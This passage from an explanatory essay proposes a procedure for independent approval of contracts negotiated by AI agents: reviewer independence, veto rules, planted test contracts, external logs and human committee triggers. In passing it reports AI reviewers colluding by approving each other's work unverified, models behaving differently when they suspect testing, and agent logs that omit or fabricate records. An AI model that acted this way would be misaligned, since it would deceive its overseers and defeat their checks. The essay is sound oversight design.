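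Using a reviewer from a different developer does less to prevent shared mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' two data sets, a different developer lowered the rate of matching errors by only 2.2 points in one and 6.6 points in the other. Handelsman had a similar weakness at Southern Peru, because he answered to a different shareholder but still wasn't neutral. The furniture maker should treat a different developer as a minimum and then check how often the new reviewer catches the old agent's mistakes.

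### Telling the reviewer to object

The second remedy is to instruct the reviewer to look for reasons to refuse. Boards do something similar when they give a committee express power to reject a deal and consider alternatives. The instruction matters because a reviewer may try to oblige a manager who asks it to "confirm that this contract is acceptable."

Adversarial instructions probably help when a model notices a problem but plays it down, but they cannot help when it does not know that a clause is dangerous. Similarly, a stronger mandate would not have given Southern Peru's committee the knowledge to value the shares.

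A reviewer that agrees with whoever asks may also find fault with everything if told to object. If it flagged 30% of the furniture maker's 9,500 sound contracts, a person would have to look at 2,850 false alarms a year. At 11 minutes each, that would take more than 500 hours, and she would soon learn to ignore them. A company could instead run the reviewer twice on each contract, much like hiring two banks with different jobs. One run would make the best case for signing and the other the best case against, and the person who decides would see both.

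### Using several reviewers

The furniture maker could also use several AI reviewers, much as a board can hire a second bank. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes and on who can stop a deal.

The table continues the illustration. It assumes that each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound contracts, and that any contract the reviewers object to goes to a person.

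| Reviewers | Harmful contracts approved, out of 500 | Sound contracts sent to a person, out of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 |
| One that shares the agent's blind spots | 350 | 475 |
| Three identical copies of that one | 350 | 475 |
| One whose errors are unrelated to the agent's | 100 | 475 |
| Three with unrelated errors, majority decides | 52 | 69 |
| Three with unrelated errors, any one can object | 4 | 1,355 |

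Real models fall somewhere between the third row and the last two. Evidence from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* suggests that a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. A vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so in most of the vote's errors, models that shared a mistake outvoted a model that had the right answer.

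The researchers conclude that no rule for combining the models' answers can recover the right one without outside help. A company that reviews contracts can get that help by sending disputed contracts to a person. If one model's objection is enough to send a contract to a person, models that share a mistake cannot outvote the one that is right. This is closer to the double approval for buyouts, where either the committee or the minority shareholders can stop the deal, than to the majority vote inside a committee.

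The drawback is more false alarms. In the last row of the table, the human reviewer would receive 1,851 contracts a year, 1,355 sound and 496 harmful. If she spent all her 1,800 hours on them, she would have about 58 minutes for each instead of 11. With a single AI reviewer whose errors are unrelated, she would receive 875 contracts and have about two hours for each. Either way, even an imperfect AI reviewer might make her much more useful. But she would also have no reason to look at the contracts that every model approved, which is where any mistakes the models share would be. Bebchuk and Kahan doubted the value of a second fairness opinion for much the same reason.

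Reviewers that deal with each other repeatedly may also stop checking. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that AI agents that check each other's work can keep approving it unverified after the reward for doing so ends, although the agents stopped doing this once they could see the full evidence. Directors who sit on each other's boards raise the same concern. The furniture maker can give each reviewer the complete negotiation log and keep the reviewers from exchanging messages with the agent or each other.

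The second check can be something other than a language model, such as a short program that compares the price with the company's limit. The program has not learned from the same text as the negotiating agent, so it is unlikely to share the agent's blind spots. In the merger study, the trained system's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the probabilities implied by market prices, where 1 would mean that the two always moved together. This is a hint that different kinds of judge notice different things. For a large merger, a committee could therefore compare an AI reviewer's view with the share price and its bank's valuation, and ask about any large disagreement. The furniture maker has no share price, but it can ask a rival supplier for a quote.

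## A procedure for third-party approval of AI-negotiated deals

Despite having capable people, special committees and banks often failed because of who hired them, how they earned their fees or what they could see. The eight steps proposed below are meant to keep the furniture maker's reviewers from failing for the same reasons. Nobody has tested the steps as a whole.

1. The principals choose the ratifier, and the negotiating agent's supplier has no say.
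2. The ratifier earns the same for a refusal as for an approval.
3. The ratifier starts work before the agent begins to bargain.
4. It receives the full record of the bargaining and gathers some information of its own.
5. It can refuse any deal, and it logs and publishes its refusals.
6. Its opinion gives a range of fair terms, the assumption that would change the verdict, and a list of what it did not examine.
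7. It pays for its own negligence, through legal liability or a bond.
8. Someone else audits its work.

### Choosing and paying the ratifier

The best evidence that it matters how reviewers are appointed and paid comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution, much as companies hire and pay the banks that judge their mergers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these audits with unannounced second measurements and found that 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading under the legal limit. Plants often paid less for an audit than honest measurements would have cost.

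Working with the state regulator, the researchers changed the arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lot and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. A technical agency repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. But the researchers tested the changes only as a package, so the results don't show which one mattered most. Checking a judgment about a contract would also be harder than repeating a pollution measurement.

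At the furniture maker, the board or the finance director should pick the ratifier, not the agent's vendor or the purchasing manager who bought the agent. Choosing well takes time, which a person buying one phone through an agent will not spend. For such buyers, a consumer group could keep a list of ratifiers and assign them at random.

The board should also ask which AI model the ratifier uses. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an auditor from 0 to 3 on who controls it, how much technology it shares with the system it audits, and who could have altered its evidence. The auditor's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator still scores 0 if it runs on the same model as the agent, and one that will not disclose its model scores at most 1. In their example of a procurement agent, an internal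 team using a second agent from the same model family would catch and report about 6% of the faults it could in principle see, while an outside firm using a different vendor's model, a rule-based program and protected records would catch and report 77% to 90%, depending on the fault. These percentages follow from inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed, so they illustrate the argument but do not confirm it.

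Neutral pay avoids the incentive to approve that a contingent fee creates. Pay is neutral if the ratifier earns as much for refusing a contract as for approving it, counting the work involved and the future business at stake. A flat fee per contract is not neutral, because refusing takes longer than approving, so the furniture maker should pay for hours worked. It should also hire the ratifier for a fixed two years, so that the ratifier cannot lose next month's business over an unpopular refusal. However, hourly pay rewards slow work, and the company may be stuck with a poor ratifier unless the contract lets it end the arrangement after the ratifier fails tests.

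### Starting before the bargaining

Southern Peru's committee began its work after Grupo México had made its proposal. A ratifier that first sees a contract after the supplier has agreed to it is in a similar position. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that requests for human approval can arrive after the important decision has been made.

The ratifier can avoid this by approving the agent's limits in advance. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes such limits as an envelope. The agent acts freely inside the envelope and asks at the edge. Outside it, the agent either hands the decision to a person or does nothing. One envelope could cover all the furniture maker's hinge purchases for a year and set a price ceiling, a latest delivery date and a cap on liability.

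The ratifier can also approve a list of facts that the agent must collect before it makes an offer. Zhao and Li's GAIA design stops an agent from bargaining until it has completed a set share of such a list. With six facts and a threshold of 70%, the agent would need five. The parties should also negotiate monitoring before the work begins, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends, so that suppliers know from the start that the company keeps a full record.

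All this delays the first negotiation, and limits go out of date. If steel prices rise by 15%, many hinge contracts will reach the price ceiling at once and go to the reviewer. A ratifier that approved the limits also judges deals it helped to shape, as a special committee does, though the ratifier takes no part in the bargaining.

### What the ratifier sees

A complete record would keep the ratifier from deciding with as little information as UOP's outside directors had, but the agent's own log can't be relied on to be complete. Zhao (2026) explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a log can leave things out even if the agent's supplier signs it and protects it against later edits. In his example, the agent's log lists three emails, while the firm's mail gateway recorded four. He cites an experiment in which edit protection on an agent's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions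 and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software caught all of them.

The furniture maker should therefore send every offer through its own mail server and give the ratifier both logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also record the plans their agents rejected. Those records would help a reviewer see whether the agent considered a cheaper supplier.

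Approvals also need a separate record. Zhao distinguishes between a click in the agent's chat window, which the agent logs, and an approval that an independent server records for one recipient and one exact document. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that ties every agent to a legally responsible person. Software would check the agent's written authority each time the agent acted, and the responsible person could withdraw that authority. The paper lists testing the idea in practice as an open question.

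Even a perfect log contains only what the two sides wrote to each other, so the ratifier needs information from elsewhere. It could ask rival suppliers for quotes on 200 contracts a year, which would cost $3,000 at 15 minutes per contract. The larger drawback is weaker confidentiality, because more people and systems would hold the suppliers' prices and the company's limits.

### Refusals and opinions

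Footprint's committee could only make a recommendation, and nobody counts the deals that banks decline to call fair. A third party that approves AI-negotiated deals needs the power to veto them and a public count of its vetoes. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) shows how a veto might be recorded. In its example, a junior lawyer working with an AI assistant approves a contract with the wrong liability cap, and a partner overrides the approval. The log keeps the old clause, the new one, the partner's reason and the type of mistake, and the firm counts the mistakes by type each quarter.

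The ratifier could publish the number of refusals for each reason every quarter. More detailed reports would help suppliers guess the company's limits, so it should publish only these totals, and some months late. The log should treat a reworded request as a second attempt at the same contract, because Krafton's chief executive got a plan he wanted by asking his chatbot again.

The opinion itself should be closer to an Australian expert's report than to a US bank's letter. Say that the agent has agreed to buy 10,000 hinges for $5,000, or 50 cents each, and the company must pay for all of them even if it needs fewer. The ratifier might write:

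- Comparable quotes run from 46 to 53 cents a hinge, so the price is inside the range, slightly above the middle.
- The approval depends on the company using at least 9,400 hinges. Below that, each hinge it uses costs more than 53 cents.
- The ratifier did not examine the supplier's finances or test a hinge.

The last item matters because a genuine record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored web pages and set aside 82 addresses because its software might not have read the full pages. For 74 of them, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every record to state whether the reading finished and what it left out. Similarly, a reviewer that stops at page 40 of a 60-page contract should have to disclose that.

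Nobody will read 10,000 such opinions, so the ratifier could write them in a standard form that software can search. Then, if the sales forecast drops by 10%, the company can list every contract whose approval depended on volume.

### Liability and a second check

The committee members in Southern Peru paid nothing for approving an unfair deal, and an AI reviewer cannot pay either. Reid and colleagues note that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it accountable for what it does. So a named person at the ratifier should sign the opinions and have the authority to withhold them, as Ghanem and Al-Bander require of auditors. The ratifier should also post a bond, perhaps $250,000, from which an insurer pays the furniture maker if the ratifier skipped a check it had promised.

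The bond should cover negligence, not every bad result. Blycha and colleagues argue that many companies would avoid using agents if they became liable for whatever their agents did and had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Liability also gives the ratifier a reason to refuse sound contracts when in doubt, because the ratifier is liable for careless approvals but not for careless refusals. To correct this, the company has to count wrong refusals too.

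An auditor who reports to the board should do that counting, because no court will. The auditor would study a random sample of approved contracts each year and also run a harder test.

### Planted contracts

The board learns almost nothing from a 99% approval rate. Suppose three ratifiers each review 10,000 contracts and refuse 100. The last column of the table shows how many of 60 bad contracts each would refuse, on average, if the auditor slipped them into its work.

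| Ratifier | Harmful contracts it received | Harmful contracts it refused | Planted contracts refused, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every fault | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Catches one fault in five | 500 | 100 | 12 |
| Refuses 1% at random | 500 | 5 | Fewer than 1 |

The board could not tell these ratifiers apart by their approval rates. In practice, it would know how many harmful contracts the auditor had planted, but not how many each ratifier had received in total.

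Other fields already run such tests. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that US airport security adds fake weapons to screeners' live X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers already know. They propose similar tests for people who oversee AI agents inside AI companies, and say they know of no published test of those reviewers. Reid and colleagues also suggest putting known bad cases into an approval queue.

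Each month the furniture maker's auditor could add five bad contracts and five sound ones to the real contracts the ratifier reviews. The signing software would hold back any of these test contracts that the ratifier approves. The faults in the bad ones should resemble those the company's own agent has missed before, because an AI reviewer may miss the same kinds of faults.

Suppose that after a year the ratifier has refused 48 of the 60 planted bad contracts, or 80%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples than the standard formula, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88% for the true refusal rate. With 240 planted contracts and the same refusal rate, the interval would narrow to about 75% to 85%.

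The total can also hide a weakness in one category. If the 60 contracts contained 20 bad prices, 20 missing approvals and 20 bad liability clauses, the ratifier might have caught all the bad prices and missing approvals but only eight of the liability clauses. Zhao found a similar pattern in a tool that checks whether agents have more permissions than they need. The tool scored 0.65 out of 1 overall, but its scores on separate data sources ranged from 0.41 to 0.96.

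The test includes 60 sound contracts because a reviewer could catch every bad one by refusing everything. If the ratifier refuses three of the sound contracts, its false alarm rate is 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 14%. The company can use both results to set a bonus that favors neither approval nor refusal, paying $200 for each correct decision beyond the first 60. A ratifier that approves or refuses all 120 planted contracts is right 60 times and earns no bonus. One that judges 48 bad and 57 sound contracts correctly earns 45 × $200, or $9,000.

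Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real performance, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The 80% is therefore best read as an upper estimate, and a low score is more informative than a high one.

### What goes to the human committee

The AI reviewer in the earlier example objects to 875 contracts a year, and a person at the ratifier can settle most of those. Some need the company's own people, but the ratifier cannot send them everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that passes five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that passes 500. The second has the worse outcome because the reviewer gets tired and starts approving actions without properly checking them.

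The furniture maker should therefore decide how many contracts a committee can study and then set the triggers to match. A production manager, an accountant and an outside lawyer could each spend an hour on 200 contracts a year, which is about four a week. They would see:

- contracts that last more than a year or promise to buy from one supplier only;
- contracts worth more than $50,000;
- contracts with unlimited liability, or with a clause that the company has never signed before;
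- contracts in which the agent broke one of its limits along the way;
- 50 contracts chosen at random from those that every AI reviewer approved.

The randomly selected contracts are the only ones likely to reveal a mistake that the models share. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a system that sorts purchases in much the same way. Routine reorders go through, while a multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director with the supplier evidence, the market analysis and the rule that triggered the review. The system also checks for patterns over a quarter, such as unusually narrow margins with new suppliers, and lowers the amount the agent can commit alone when it finds them.

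People can also review badly when they have plenty of time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people who oversaw a programming agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. The committee would do better to ask a specific question, such as what the company would owe if it stopped ordering in June.

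### Cost and delay

The table uses $60 an hour for people's time, and its other prices are assumptions too.

| Check | Work in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | 10,000 contracts at 50 cents | $5,000 |
| Ratifier's human reviewer | One hour on each of 875 contracts | $52,500 |
| Committee | Three people, one hour each, on 200 contracts | $36,000 |
| Rival quotes | 15 minutes on each of 200 contracts | $3,000 |
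| Planted contracts | 180 hours to prepare 120 | $10,800 |
| Accuracy bonus | 45 correct decisions at $200 | $9,000 |
| Audit sample | Two hours on each of 50 contracts | $6,000 |
| Bond | 4% of $250,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | $132,300 |

This cost is about a fifth more than the $108,000 the company spends on its one employee, and 0.26% of its $50 million in purchases. If 500 contracts a year would each do $1,000 of harm and the procedure stops 80% of them, it prevents $400,000 of harm, or $340,000 at 68%, the bottom of the interval. But the procedure loses money if fewer than about 1.5% of the contracts are harmful, so a company should sample its contracts before building any of this. Much of the cost would not shrink for a firm with only 500 contracts a year, so small firms would have to share a ratifier.

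A buyer who compares AI reviewers by accuracy alone can badly misjudge how much human review they will have to pay for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other needed 29.6%. At 10,000 contracts a year, the first system would require 960 more human reviews.

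Delay is a smaller problem than it looks. The AI reviewer takes minutes, so about nine contracts in ten would hardly wait. Disputed contracts might wait a day, and those sent to the committee up to a week. Some suppliers will withdraw their offers in that time, but an unsigned contract does no damage while it waits, unlike an agent that is already acting. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, yet stopping the run took another two and a half hours. If the queue grows too long, Reid and colleagues recommend pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. The company should not respond by giving each contract less time.

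### Reviewers who become too comfortable

A ratifier that works for the same company for years may become reluctant to displease it. Rotation, the usual remedy, was not enough in Gujarat, where the rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and required auditors to renew their certificates every two years. The auditors still reported false readings until the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them.

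The planted contracts also give early warning if the ratifier starts refusing fewer of them. If it refused 48 of 60 in its first year and 33 of 60 in its third, the intervals would be 68% to 88% and 42% to 67%, so chance would probably not explain the drop. An AI reviewer can change suddenly when its maker updates the model, so the auditor should repeat the tests after every update. The tests don't protect the company if the auditor and the ratifier become friends, so the board should replace the auditor on a different schedule from the ratifier.

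### Owners who no longer know what binds them

A shareholder who lets a committee judge a merger delegates one decision, receives cash and has no further obligations, whereas the furniture maker remains bound by its 10,000 contracts. After a few years, its staff may not know which suppliers it can leave, or what it would owe if sales fell by a third. Even if every contract is fair on its own, the company could be unable to run its business without asking the agent what the company has promised.

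Better approval does not solve this problem. Zhao points out that even a formal approval on an independent server does not show what the person understood. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished work and need to supervise agents as they work. Reid and colleagues warn that overseers may lose the skills they need, and advise reserving some decisions for people.

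The furniture maker can slow this loss in several ways. It can restrict the agent to a library of, say, 40 clauses that its managers have read, and send anything else to the committee. It would lose some deals, but the contracts would stay short enough to explain. Each quarter, its software can produce a one-page statement showing what the company would owe if it stopped buying, which contracts it cannot leave within 90 days, and where it depends on one supplier. Employees can also negotiate 100 contracts a year without the agent, which would cost $27,000 if each takes four and a half hours.

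These measures would preserve a general understanding of the company's position, but not knowledge of every contract. Large companies already sign many agreements that few of their managers have read, but with agents, the number and complexity of contracts can grow without anyone deciding that they should. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in selected completed cases, and why. The board could ask its managers to do the same with five signed contracts each quarter. If they cannot explain what the company has promised, the board should let the agent make fewer contracts, even if the prices are good.
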